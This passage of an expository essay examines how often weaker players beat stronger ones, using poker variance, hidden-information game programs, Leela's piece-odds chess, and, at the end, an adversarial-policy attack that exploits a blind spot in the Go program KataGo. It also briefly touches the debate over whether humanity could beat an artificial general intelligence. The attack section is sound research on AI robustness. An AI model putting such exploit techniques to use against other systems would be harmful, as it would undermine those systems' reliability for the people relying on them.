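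The same contrast appeared in Laskos's endgames, where Stockfish beat the amateur-level program from about 30% of the positions that two versions of Stockfish almost always drew. The extra wins came from the weaker program's errors, and a human playing a full game has many more chances to make mistakes.

A forecaster needs to know who the opponent is as well as how strong the favourite is. Stockfish will very probably beat a grandmaster in any given game, but it won only 41 of 100 games against the engine Reckless, even from openings designed to produce decisive games. The winner of the whole match was much easier to forecast, since Stockfish had won the previous eleven finals.

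Engine help can also change the forecast for the same person. Someone who would lose almost every unaided game against Stockfish could probably draw most correspondence games against it if he were allowed to run Stockfish himself. He would hardly understand chess any better, but he would make far fewer losing mistakes.

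## Luck and hidden information in poker and similar games

Every hand of poker involves both luck and hidden information, so poker results alone can't show which does more to help the weaker player. Other games have hidden information but little or no luck, and programs have played some of the best humans at three of them.

### How far the deal outweighs skill

In no-limit Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker, each player holds two private cards. Players share five face-up cards and can bet as many chips as they have in front of them. Two players have to bet before each deal, and the larger of these forced bets, the big blind, is the usual unit for measuring winnings.

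Suppose a player is skilled enough to win an average of 5 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard deviation of 100 big blinds. After n blocks of 100 hands, his expected winnings are 5n big blinds and the standard deviation is 100√n, so his chance of being ahead is Φ(0.05√n), where Φ is again the area under the bell curve.

| Hands played | Average lead | Standard deviation | Chance of being ahead |
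|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 100 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 316 | 56% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 69% |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 3,162 | 94% |

Online players play 60 to 80 hands an hour at one table, or about 350 in a five-hour evening. After that many hands, the better player is ahead 54% of the time. After 10,000 hands, or roughly 140 hours, the better player still has nearly a one-in-three chance of being behind. A 99% chance of being ahead would take about 216,000 hands.

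Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder (2015), in *Beyond Chance?*, ran the simulations that Duersch and colleagues cite. They used records of 76.9 million hands that some 600,000 accounts had played for money over a year. They ranked everyone who had played at least 1,000 hands in the first six months, dividing each player's win rate by its standard error so that a short lucky run would count for little. They then drew random hands that the best 1% and the worst 1% had played in the next six months, and checked which group was ahead. The better players were behind 47% of the time after 10 hands, 43% after 100, 29% after 1,000 and 4% after 10,000. Their chance of being ahead reached 75% after 1,471 hands.

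Using separate periods was important because a player who gets good cards bets more aggressively and also wins more, so luck looks like skill when both are measured over the same hands. An expert report for an American court in 2012 had put the figure at only a few hundred hands, but it measured playing style and winnings together in this way.

The best group won 21.2 big blinds per 100 hands more than the worst. Together with the percentages above, this gap implies a standard deviation of about 85 big blinds per 100 hands for each player, close to the 100 in the illustration. The illustration needs more hands mainly because its edge is less than a quarter as large. Comparing the best and worst 10% of players instead of the best and worst 1% raises the number of hands from 1,471 to 6,512. Players faced whoever sat down at their table rather than the other group, and Potter van Loon and colleagues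 expected skill to show sooner if the best and worst had met directly.

Luck obscures even large differences in skill when we look at individual players' results. Of the players in the top tenth for the first six months, only 21% were in the top tenth again for the next six, and 5% fell to the bottom tenth. A player's earlier win rate explained about 2% of the variation in later win rates. Pooling the same players into 100 groups by rank, each with a million hands or more in each period, raised this figure to 67% because most of the luck averaged out.

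### Shorter matches and higher stakes

The format of a match can change how much skill counts, even when the rules of each hand stay the same. Lambrecht (2020), in *Measuring skill and chance in different versions of Poker*, used Duersch and colleagues' method to rate players in several formats of two-player online poker match, each played until one player has all the chips. In a regular match, players start with 75 big blinds each. In a "hyper-turbo" match, they start with 25 each and have less time for each decision. The table shows how often a player at the 99th percentile would beat one at the 1st, and how many matches the stronger player would need for a 75% chance of winning more than half of them.

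| Format | Entry fee | Chance of winning a match | Matches needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas hold'em, regular | $3.50 | 66.9% | 5 |
| Texas hold'em, hyper-turbo | $3.50 | 54.4% | 59 |
| Texas hold'em, hyper-turbo | $60 | 54.1% | 67 |
| Omaha, regular | $3.50 | 68.8% | 3 |
| Omaha, hyper-turbo | $3.50 | 55.4% | 39 |

Cutting the starting chips to a third removes about three-quarters of the better player's advantage. Many hyper-turbo matches end within a few hands, often because both players bet all their chips before any shared card appears, which leaves them no more decisions to make. Lambrecht could not tell how much of the effect came from having fewer chips and how much from the time pressure.

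The gap was smaller at higher stakes. The cards are no more random at $60 than at $3.50, so the most likely explanation is Lambrecht's suggestion that people who play for more money tend to be closer to the best possible play and therefore closer to each other. The difference is small, though, and is based on 617 regular players at the higher stakes.

In Omaha, each player holds four private cards instead of the two in Texas hold'em. More of each deal is hidden, yet skill seems to matter slightly more. The regular Omaha figure comes from only 153 regular players, but the hyper-turbo figure, which comes from nearly 3,000, also suggests that skill matters more in Omaha. This may simply be because Omaha attracts a wider range of players. Still, if hidden information were the main protection for weak poker players, doubling the number of private cards should have helped them.

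### Why a good player has to bluff

A player's actions can reveal what he knows, and a small game shows how he can prevent this. Ann and Ben each put one chip in the pot. Ann draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low and looks at it in secret. She can then bet two more chips or check, which means betting nothing. If she checks, she shows the card, and she wins the pot if it is high and Ben wins it if it is low. If she bets, Ben can fold and lose his chip, or call by adding two chips. If he calls, Ann shows the card and the same rule decides the winner.

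Ann should always bet with a high card. With a low card, she does better by bluffing sometimes than by always or never bluffing. If she never bluffs, Ben can fold every time she bets, and if she always bluffs, he can call every time. She breaks even in both cases.

Let b be the share of low cards on which Ann bluffs and c the share of bets that Ben calls. With a high card, Ann wins 3 chips if Ben calls and 1 if he folds, an average of 1 + 2c. With a low card, she loses 1 chip if she checks. If she bluffs, she wins 1 when Ben folds and loses 3 when he calls, an average of 1 − 4c. Averaging over the two cards gives her profit per hand:

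profit = b + c − 2bc

| | Ben never calls | Ben calls half the time | Ben always calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann never bluffs | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ann bluffs half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ann always bluffs | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Ann averages half a chip per hand if she bluffs on half her low cards, whatever Ben does, and Ben can hold her to that average by calling half the time. Each has to choose at random, which game theorists call using a mixed strategy, because the other could exploit any pattern. Since Ann's seat is worth half a chip per hand, a fair match would have the players swap seats after every hand. A player who bluffs half the time in Ann's seat and calls half the time in Ben's then has an equilibrium strategy, so he cannot lose on average whatever his opponent does.

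The equilibrium strategy keeps this guarantee but wins less than it could against weak players. Suppose Ben always calls, as many beginners do. Ann would make a whole chip per hand by never bluffing, but the equilibrium strategy still earns her only half a chip. If she stops bluffing and Ben notices, though, he can start folding and reduce her profit to zero. Exploiting a weak player therefore makes Ann exploitable too. The risk is usually worth taking against a beginner, but much less so against an opponent who may be setting a trap.

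An equilibrium player profits from some mistakes. A player in Ann's seat who checks with a high card wins 1 chip, but betting would have won an average of 2 if Ben calls half the time. Real poker allows many such mistakes, so an equilibrium strategy will beat most people over enough hands, though more slowly than a strategy designed around their particular weaknesses.

The same guarantee can protect the weaker side. In rock-paper-scissors, anyone who rolls a die to choose each throw has an expected score of one half against every opponent, however intelligent. Neither side gets lucky cards, and the die only hides the player's choice, but skill can't affect the average result. People can't protect themselves this way in poker because the game is too large for them to work out the equilibrium strategy. Computers have come close in one version. Lambrecht notes that in 2015 researchers announced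 a solution to two-player hold'em with fixed bet sizes. A program that follows the solution has essentially reached the skill ceiling, and even a far more capable opponent could win almost nothing from it on average.

### Programs against poker professionals

No-limit hold'em was harder because players can choose any bet size. Between 2016 and 2019, three programs beat professionals at it: DeepStack, from a team led by the University of Alberta, and Libratus and Pluribus, built by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm. All three computed much of their strategy during the hand, which *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) describes as key to their success.

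Showing that a program was better required either a very long match or a way to subtract luck from the results, such as AIVAT, the method used for DeepStack and Pluribus. Whenever a card is dealt, AIVAT compares the estimated value of the new situation with the average over all the cards that could have come, and subtracts the difference from the final result. Wins with good cards and losses with bad cards therefore count for less. These corrections average zero, so poor estimates don't favour either side, though they remove less of the luck. AIVAT can also correct for the program's own random choices, because the researchers know their probabilities.

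Suppose Ann and Ben both play the equilibrium in their game. Ann wins 2 chips on average with a high card and loses 1 with a low card, so her overall average is a gain of half a chip. The correction subtracts 1.5 chips from her result after a high card and adds 1.5 after a low one. This leaves her average unchanged but reduces the variance of her results from 3.75 to 1.5, so an observer needs only 40% as many hands to measure her edge equally well.

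| Program | Opponents | Hands | Big blinds won per 100 hands | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack (2016) | 33 professionals, one at a time | 44,852 | 48.6 | under 2.5 |
| Libratus (2017) | 4 specialists in the two-player game | 120,000 | 14.7 | about 4 |
| Pluribus (2019) | 5 professionals at the same table | 10,000 | 4.8 | 2.5 |

DeepStack won 49.2 big blinds per 100 hands before any correction for luck, a little over four standard errors above zero. Correcting for luck with AIVAT hardly changed the estimate but shrank its standard error, putting the result more than twenty standard errors above zero. Reaching that precision without the correction would have taken about 25 times as many hands. For Libratus, the organisers dealt the same cards at two tables and gave the program one side's hand at the first table and the other side's at the second, so that good deals roughly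 cancelled out.

The three win rates can't be used to rank the programs because the opponents differed so much. Libratus faced the strongest two-player specialists and won less than a third as much per hand as DeepStack. Pluribus played six-player poker, where an equilibrium strategy doesn't guarantee against losing. Its lead was just under two standard errors, so a single match would have been moderate evidence that it was better. In a separate test, five copies of Pluribus played against one professional and won 3.2 big blinds per 100 hands over 10,000 hands, with a standard error of 1.5.

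Libratus also fits the claim that people can foresee a stronger player's win without foreseeing the moves. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), it made aggressive "overbets" (bets larger than the pot), which were not then part of top-level human play. But nobody could have been confident that it would win a short session. At the win rate and standard error in the table, Libratus would have been ahead of one of these professionals after an evening's 350 hands at most about 58% of the time.

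### Hidden information without a deal

The board game Stratego has no cards or dice. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of various ranks on one side of a board, then tries to capture the opponent's flag. When two pieces meet, both players see their ranks and the lower one comes off the board. A hold'em opponent can hold 1,326 different pairs of cards, while a Stratego player can arrange the pieces in more than 10³³ ways. Stratego's results are still not random, so the amount of hidden information does not determine how often the weaker side wins.

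*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents Ataraxos, a Stratego program that learned by playing against itself. Over three weeks, it won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1 against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who had topped the ranking for over 600 weeks. At the 2025 world championship, where anyone attending could challenge it, the program won 38 games and lost 2.

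In Fog of War chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to, and they win by capturing the king. The rules involve no chance, and both sides start from the usual position. Zhang and Sandholm's program, Obscuro, won 97 of 100 games against people rated 1450 to 2006 on Chess.com. It then beat the top-ranked player, rated 2318, 16 games to 4.

In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) tested a program on an online war game. Two players expand across a grid and try to capture each other's base, but they see only the squares next to their own territory. Only the map and the starting positions are random. The program finished first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month trial and beat the two strongest human players.

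| Game | Human opponent | Program's wins | Draws | Losses | Score | Equivalent rating lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratego | Niemeijer | 15 | 4 | 1 | 85% | 301 |
| Barrage Stratego | Niemeijer | 31 | 5 | 14 | 67% | 123 |
| Fog of War chess | Top-ranked player | 16 | 0 | 4 | 80% | 241 |
| Generals.io | Mithraaaa | 189 | 0 | 67 | 74% | 180 |
| Generals.io | shimatetsu | 32 | 0 | 18 | 64% | 100 |

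Some of these matches were short, so the order of the rows means little. A 16–4 result, for example, is consistent with a true score from about 56% to 94%. The program was clearly the better player in every match except perhaps the last, where an equal player would have done as well about 3% of the time.

A longer game with more pieces seems to help the stronger side. In Barrage, a short form of Stratego with 8 pieces a side, good play involves more bluffing and risk. Against the same opponent, the program Ataraxos scored 67% at Barrage and 85% at the full game. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the gap is about two standard errors and Sokota and colleagues trained a separate version of the program for each game. But it is consistent with the poker evidence that shorter matches favour the weaker player.

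Niemeijer's defeat also shows that human results can mislead about a game's skill ceiling, because the top players were close to each other in strength but far from the best possible play. Max Roelofs, three times runner-up in the world championship, told the researchers that margins between top Stratego players are razor thin because everybody has to take risks. A forecaster might have wrongly concluded from those margins that nobody could score 85% against a champion.

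The Stratego program Ataraxos was better than its opponents at estimating what the other side was hiding and at placing its pieces to suit many possibilities. People who played it reported that it felt "preternaturally lucky", because it always seemed to have the right piece in the right place and its gambles kept succeeding, but Stratego has no luck of that kind.

### How the weaker side still wins

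Zhang and Sandholm point out that any player, however weak, has some chance of beating Obscuro at Fog of War chess, because Obscuro can lose in two moves. Suppose Obscuro is playing Black. White advances the pawn in front of a bishop, and Obscuro moves its queen's pawn two squares. White then brings out the queen, attacking the black king along an open diagonal. Obscuro can't see the queen, and if it advances the pawn again instead of blocking the diagonal, White takes the king.

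They don't regard this as a mistake, because if Black guarded against the queen every time, White could leave it on its starting square and use the extra move to gain an advantage elsewhere. Good players accept a small risk of sudden defeat in exchange for better positions in most games. In 10,000 games that Obscuro played against itself, ten ended within six moves a side, all because one player had left open this diagonal or the matching one on White's side.

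Another position from those games shows how hidden information can help a player who is behind. White has slightly less material in an endgame and gives up a rook to lure the black king forward. White can then attack the king with a bishop from either of two squares, and Black has to guess which. By choosing between the squares at random, White wins at least half the time, even against a perfect opponent. In ordinary chess, a perfect defender would see where the bishop was and move the king to safety.

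The same position shows a drawback of equilibrium play. Giving up the rook is probably White's best move against a perfect opponent. Against a weak one, White could expect to win the endgame anyway, and the gamble loses half of those wins. Obscuro doesn't estimate its opponent's strength, so it takes the same gamble against beginners and champions. A stronger player who does this loses some games they didn't need to risk.

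Hidden information also reduces draws. When Obscuro played itself, 16% of games were drawn, compared with 88% to 98% when AlphaZero played itself at ordinary chess. Some of the difference comes from the rules, since a player without legal moves loses and a lone king can still win, and some comes from Obscuro being further from perfect play. But a player can also lose a queen to a piece he never saw, which leaves him too far behind to draw. Most of the 20 games against the top-ranked human ended after one side lost material this way. The stronger player therefore has more chances both to win and to lose than in ordinary chess.

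### How much certainty hidden information costs

The formula-based forecast gives Stockfish an expected score of 0.99 against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. None of the programs in the table came close to that against the best humans. Hidden information may explain part of the difference, but these programs may also have a smaller skill advantage over people than Stockfish has. Nobody has measured the two effects separately.

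In 1,069 rated games against humans, Straka and colleagues' program won more often the weaker its opponent was.

| Opponent's rating on the site | Games | Program's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 158 | 69.6% |
| 90–99 | 330 | 79.7% |
| 80–89 | 235 | 84.3% |
| Below 80 | 346 | 88.4% |

There is no sign of a cap, though an equally dominant chess engine would lose far less often to the lowest group than more than one game in ten. Obscuro lost only three of 100 games against its weaker opponents and won all 1,000 against a program that moved at random. If its true chance of losing to the random player were above 0.3%, it would win 1,000 games in a row less than one time in twenty.

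A complete beginner at poker can be dealt two aces, and he will often win with them however badly he plays. But hidden information gave the random player in Fog of War chess almost no protection, because he had to find good moves to take advantage of what his opponent couldn't see. It does protect a random player in rock-paper-scissors, where every throw is as good as every other. How much hidden information protects the weaker side depends on how much of the contest is pure guessing about the opponent, rather than choices that are better or worse whatever the opponent is hiding.

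Poker's uncertainty over a short session comes mostly from the deal. A player who wins 80% of individual games of Fog of War chess wins a best-of-five match 94% of the time. Libratus would have needed more than 20,000 hands of poker to have a 94% chance of leading its human opponents, even with part of the luck removed. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because a game of Fog of War chess averages 58 moves a side and a hand of poker involves only a few decisions. Even so, 20,000 hands contain far more decisions than five games do.

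Hidden information can also make it misleading to add rating gaps together. Sokota and colleagues warn that the random choices in good Stratego play can make A's lead over C smaller than the sum of A's lead over B and B's lead over C. A forecast that added those two leads would then overstate A's chances against C.

One benefit of playing at random for the stronger side is that opponents find it harder to learn from defeat. Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, had time to prepare between games, and earned an extra $100 for each win. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, considered this a large handicap for the program. Obscuro's opponent could study the first ten games overnight before playing the other ten. Neither opponent found a weakness he could exploit often enough to change the result.

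The results of DeepMind's DeepNash, an earlier Stratego program, show that opponents and conditions still matter. In 2022 it won 42 of 50 games against people who didn't know they were playing a program, on a website that most strong players had already left. At the 2023 world championship it won 19 games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who challenged it beat it.

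## Matches that a rating gap mispredicts

A rating gap can mispredict a match when the game starts uneven, or when the players' results against others are a poor guide to their results against each other. In an odds game, the stronger player starts with a handicap, such as a missing piece, and the forecast can be wrong by more than a thousand rating points. It can be just as wrong when someone trains to beat one particular opponent, as happened to the best Go programs.

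### An amateur with an extra queen

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), titotal tried to find how much extra material an amateur needs to beat Stockfish. He estimated his own strength at about 1100 on FIDE's scale and Stockfish 14's at 3549. The logistic formula gives him one win in 1.3 million games for that gap of 2,449 points, and he suspected his real chance was even lower. He then removed pieces from Stockfish's side and played it on Lichess at the highest setting, where it takes about a second per move.

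When Stockfish played without its queen, he won at the first attempt and lost only one game in ten. He played safely and traded pieces whenever he could. By the usual count, in which a pawn is worth one point and a queen nine, he started with 39 points to Stockfish's 30. Trading all the knights and bishops would make it 27 to 18. His lead would then grow from 30% to 50%, and Stockfish would have fewer pieces to set traps with.

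When he removed two of Stockfish's bishops instead, he split four games. When he removed only a rook, he lost about 20 games in a row before getting a draw, and he needed about 30 more to get his first win. A rook usually stays in its corner through the opening, so he was in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms early in each game. He also played a few games with only a knight removed and lost them all badly.

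These results give the number of rating points that each handicap takes off the stronger side's lead. Applying the usual formula to the reduced lead then gives the expected score.

| Missing from Stockfish's side | titotal's score | Price in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| Rook | about 3% | 1,850 |
| Two bishops | 50% | 2,450 |
| Queen | 90% | 2,830 |

These rating values are rough because they come from few games and each includes any error in the 2,449-point gap, which depends on adding rating differences along a long chain of opponents. Still, a queen's advantage clearly made a hopeless contest easy for the weaker player.

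Robert Miles compared humanity fighting an artificial general intelligence to an amateur who plays a grandmaster and can't expect to win. Titotal replied that with an extra queen he could beat a grandmaster, and Stockfish too. He argued that a large enough disadvantage makes a task too hard for any intelligence, so the smarter side's victory isn't obvious. He granted that the experiment provides very little evidence about how large an advantage people would need outside chess.

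He also quoted the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who believes that a handicap is worth more between good players. Kaufman estimates that a knight handicap is worth about 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is around the level of an International Master. It is worth perhaps 600 when a 2400 player gives odds to an 1800, 200 when an 1100 gives odds to a 900, and around 50 among average eight-year-olds. Weak players often blunder away a whole piece, so an extra one at the start doesn't last. This is why Titotal's father used to beat him despite starting without a queen.

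### An engine that expects mistakes

Stockfish looks for the move that does best against the best replies. When it is a queen down, almost every move loses to those replies, so this method is a poor guide to which moves a person would find difficult. It may well make a trade that is objectively its least bad option but makes the game much easier for the person. A poker program playing an equilibrium strategy has a similar shortcoming against beginners.

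The volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero have built versions of their program for odds games. They first added a setting called Contempt, which makes the program play as if its opponent were weaker. This helped, but the network still had little experience of playing with pieces missing. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that the network's play quickly got worse as more pieces were removed, and that without a bishop it seemed to evaluate positions as if the bishop were still there.

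The next step was to train new networks. Kaufman, who runs the programs on his home computers, gives some details in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. The team starts from a strong existing network and generates between 100,000 and 500,000 games in which Leela, a piece down, plays against networks that imitate human players. From these games, the new network learns how to play with a piece missing and how people tend to play against it.

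A third improvement changed the search. Leela explores a tree of possible continuations and spends more visits on the moves that look better for the side to move. The longer it searches, the better the replies it finds for its opponent, so it eventually finds the way out of a trap that most people would fall into, and rejects the trap. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) introduced a method that prevents this. Once the program has visited one of the opponent's positions a set number of times, it stops learning which reply is best and keeps sampling the replies in the proportions it had reached by then. The simulated opponent therefore keeps making mistakes while Leela searches further ahead for its own side.

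Joshi tested both kinds of search at queen odds against the same opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

More searching normally makes a chess program stronger. Here, the ordinary version won less often when it searched 20,000 positions instead of 800, because the extra search improved its play against a perfect opponent, which it would never face. The size of the improvement may be specific to this opponent, but Joshi also reports a gain of about 150 rating points against people online.

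The resulting moves can look bad. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* shows Leela retreating a knight to a worse square to avoid a trade, and choosing strange pawn structures that few people have experience with. A member of a computer-chess forum suggested that such tricks would probably fail against other engines. Kaufman (2025) disagreed in the same thread, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, arguing that being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4 against any opponent. titotal gives the same reason for the side that is ahead to trade pieces.

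Leela still depends on its opponent's mistakes. In a level game, the stronger side wins only if the weaker one makes a losing mistake. The limit is stricter when Leela starts a queen down, because its position is already lost and it can't force even a draw. Its human opponent has to give up the win for Leela to draw, and the draw as well for Leela to win.

### Knight odds against grandmasters

Titotal found a record of a grandmaster winning 80% of his games at knight odds against the engine Komodo. A later version, Komodo Dragon, did better, with 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses in three matches against grandmasters. Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) compares those results with an unofficial match at the same time limit, 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move, in which a specialised Leela network won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2 against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman.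 If the two engines' opponents were equally strong, Leela was about 400 rating points stronger than Komodo Dragon at knight odds.

The table shows grandmasters' results against Leela at knight odds. A time limit of 3+2 means three minutes for the game plus two seconds per move. Leela used an ordinary network and Contempt against Navara, and a specialised network against the others.

| Grandmaster | Time limit | Wins | Draws | Losses | Grandmaster's score |
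|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara, March 2024 | mostly 3+2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 70% |
| Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024 | 15+10 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 17% |
| Awonder Liang, December 2024 | mostly 3+2 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 32% |
| Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | 60+30 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 56% |
| Fabiano Caruana, January 2025 | 3+2 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 6% |
| Hikaru Nakamura, May 2025 | 3+2 | 1 | 2 | 13 | 12.5% |

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) attributes the change between the Navara and Liang matches to the new network, since the two men had almost the same rating. However, all of the measured improvement came from fast chess. In the 3+2 games, Navara scored 75% and Liang 20%, a swing of about 430 rating points in Leela's favour. In the slower games, each scored 2½ out of 4, though four games are too few to show that the new network made no difference at slower speeds.

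Benjamin's match was the first at knight odds with a classical time limit. He won the first two games, and Leela then won one and drew the rest, saving the last from a losing endgame. His FIDE rating was 2473, so Leela performed at about 2430. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) gives a count, made in the same month, of 177 games that Mario Villanueva had played against Leela, mostly at 3+2. Villanueva was rated 2454, only 19 points below Benjamin, but he lost 169 of the games and won two. Kaufman put Leela's performance against him at about 3050. The handicap was the same, so thinking time probably accounts for most of the 600-point difference, though Leela also searched 50% more positions per move after its first day against Benjamin.

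Nakamura intended to play three games but played sixteen, hoping for a second win that he didn't get. He scored 12.5%, while other players in the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version, without a win, according to Kaufman (2025) in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*. Kaufman thought the contest would be about even for Nakamura at ten minutes a game plus five seconds a move.

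Nakamura later played 14 games at rook odds, a slightly larger handicap, and lost 9½–4½ despite having White in eight of them. He had expected the larger handicap to help him more. He also drew a match of one-minute-style "bullet" games in which Leela played without its queen.

Extra time helps the player with the extra material much more than it helps Leela. Leela finds most of its good moves in a second or two, while a person needs time to notice a threat or check that a trade is safe. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* concludes that anyone strong enough to win at knight odds in a long game must have a "fair time control", a speed at which that player and Leela are evenly matched. A forecast for an odds game therefore has to specify the time control as well as the missing piece.

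### Rook odds in Jerusalem

The most carefully organised test took place on 29 November 2025. Nineteen players at a club in Jerusalem played Leela over the internet with 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, the organisers paid prizes for wins and draws so that people would play seriously, and the setting ruled out cheating. Leela moved at blitz speed, and one home computer ran up to twelve games at once.

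Leela played 31 games against humans without one of its rooks, winning 18, drawing 8 and losing 5. The humans' ratings averaged 2166, and they scored nine points, or 29%. Suppose Leela's rating in ordinary chess at that speed is 3500, somewhat below the 3700 usually given for Stockfish. The raw rating gap would then be 1,334 points, and the logistic formula would predict a total score of 0.014 for the humans.

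Leela scored 71% against that field without the rook, which is a performance rating of 2321. Playing without the rook therefore lowered its performance by about 1,200 points, or about 1,000 if its ordinary rating at that speed is really 3300. The performance rating has a standard error of nearly 60 points from chance alone. It may also be a little low, because 12 of the 17 people who played at rook odds were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players are often better than their ratings.

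Even with an extra rook, nobody beat Leela with an accuracy below 97%, by Lichess's measure of how closely a player's moves match an engine's, and some people lost with 90% to 92%. Leela kept the position complicated and gradually reduced its deficit, until one serious error by its opponent made the game close. After that, a few small errors were usually enough for the opponent to lose. The five people who beat Leela simplified into winning endgames.

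Leela also lost points because it is configured for an opponent strong enough to score 50% at the given odds, so it often allows an early draw by repeating moves when the opening has gone badly. Weaker players gladly took those draws, while stronger ones played on. Leela's performance rating against titled players was 2417, higher than against the field as a whole.

At blitz, the same program had a performance rating of 2909 when playing without a rook in 59 games against grandmasters from the world's top 50. This is nearly 600 points above its Jerusalem result, a gap almost the same as the one between Villanueva's fast games and Benjamin's slow ones. From these results, Leela Chess Zero estimates that a fair classical match would need an opponent rated about 2400 at rook odds and about 2600 at knight odds.

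### One winner in the 2026 challenge

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to win a series of 30 blitz games in which Leela started without its queen and its opponent without a knight. Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, played mostly with three minutes a side, and Kaufman then added one second per move. Several grandmasters and nine International Masters still scored well below even, except for Felix Xie, who lost 32–25. Jeffery Xiong, whose FIDE blitz rating was over 2700, then won 20–14 after losing more games than he won on his first day.

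Leela performed at about 2582 on FIDE's blitz scale in the slower games. A 2700 player should score about 67% against a 2582 player. Xiong scored 59%, a difference that chance could easily produce over 34 games. So a rating that includes the handicap gives a reasonable forecast, at least for Xiong. Some others rated above 2582 did worse than the formula predicts, and Xiong credited his practice in fast games against the queen-odds version. Kaufman expected that winning a second challenge, with both of Leela's knights missing, would again take someone of about Xiong's strength.

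In *Queen for Knight challenge*, the chess programmer Whittington (2026) objected that blitz results prove little because people make such simple errors at that speed. Kaufman agreed that Leela would perform several hundred points lower in long games. He preferred blitz for prize events partly because strong players are willing to play it and partly because it makes secret engine use easier to catch. The objection is right that blitz results are a poor guide to slow chess. Blitz results are still valid for blitz, though, and people sometimes have to make decisions at that speed.

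### Why a million online games flatter Leela

By December 2025, Leela's odds versions had played over a million games on Lichess, about 698,000 of them at queen odds. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* plots the results for various handicaps by the human opponent's rating, and warns that these results probably make Leela look stronger than it is.

One reason is that players choose when to stop. Someone who starts winning regularly tends to lose interest or move to a smaller handicap, while someone who keeps losing often tries again. One commenter, with a blitz rating of about 2470, played some 70 games at queen odds and stopped once he had learned to score above 50%, so the record includes all of his early losses but none of the wins he might have had later. People also tend to copy Leela's speed and move faster than they need to. They resign sooner than they would against a person, because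 the games don't affect their ratings and Leela always accepts a rematch.

A single frequent player can also distort the figures. One bar in the graphs stands out because one user had played more than a thousand games. The article's main contributor guessed that estimates of Leela's strength from these data were a couple of hundred points too high. The Jerusalem event avoided most of these problems, but it included only 31 games at rook odds.

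Even a correction of a few hundred points leaves a large gap between Leela and Stockfish at queen odds. Titotal scored 90% against Stockfish at those odds, which puts Stockfish about 380 points below him, or at roughly 720 on FIDE's scale. Using his Lichess rapid rating of 1600 instead gives about 1220. In 2024 the Leela Chess Zero project rated its queen-odds version at 2000 to 2700, depending on the time limit. The lower end is almost 800 points above the higher figure for Stockfish, although Stockfish is stronger in ordinary chess. Titotal played only ten games, but even if he and Stockfish were really evenly matched at those odds, Leela would still be about 400 points ahead.

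The number of rating points a handicap takes from the stronger side therefore depends heavily on how that side has trained, and it has kept falling. Kaufman reports in *LeelaPieceOdds upgraded* that one new network gained about 100 points on average at several handicaps, measured against programs that imitate people. A later network for queen odds added about 50. Titotal was right that a large enough handicap lets a weaker player beat a far stronger one, and people with enough time still beat Leela at queen odds. But he measured the effect of handicaps with a program not built to give odds, and a grandmaster who relied on such measurements in 2025 would have wrongly expected to beat Leela at knight odds in blitz.

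### A Go program with a blind spot

Leela's odds versions learn the weaknesses of people in general, and an attacker can go further by learning those of one particular program. The methods are similar enough that a contributor to Kaufman's thread proposed borrowing a search technique from an attack on KataGo, a free Go program much stronger than any human.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues described that attack in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). They trained a program solely to beat a copy of KataGo that did not learn from its defeats. When the attacking program searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies instead of assuming the best ones. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones.

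Their first successful attacker exploited a scoring rule by getting KataGo to end the game early, while stones that human players would have counted as dead were still on the board. Many Go players dismissed this as a technicality. The second attacker beat KataGo without relying on the scoring rule. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. The attacker lets KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it.

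This attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings strong enough to beat any human. It still won most games when KataGo examined ten million positions a move, so more thinking time did not fix the weakness. Yet amateurs who would have no chance against KataGo can beat the attacker.

People can learn the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the research team, studied the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time, without a computer's help. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a competent human would expect to beat anyone. The stronger player usually gives the handicap, as in chess odds games, but Pelrine was weaker than the bot by any normal measure.

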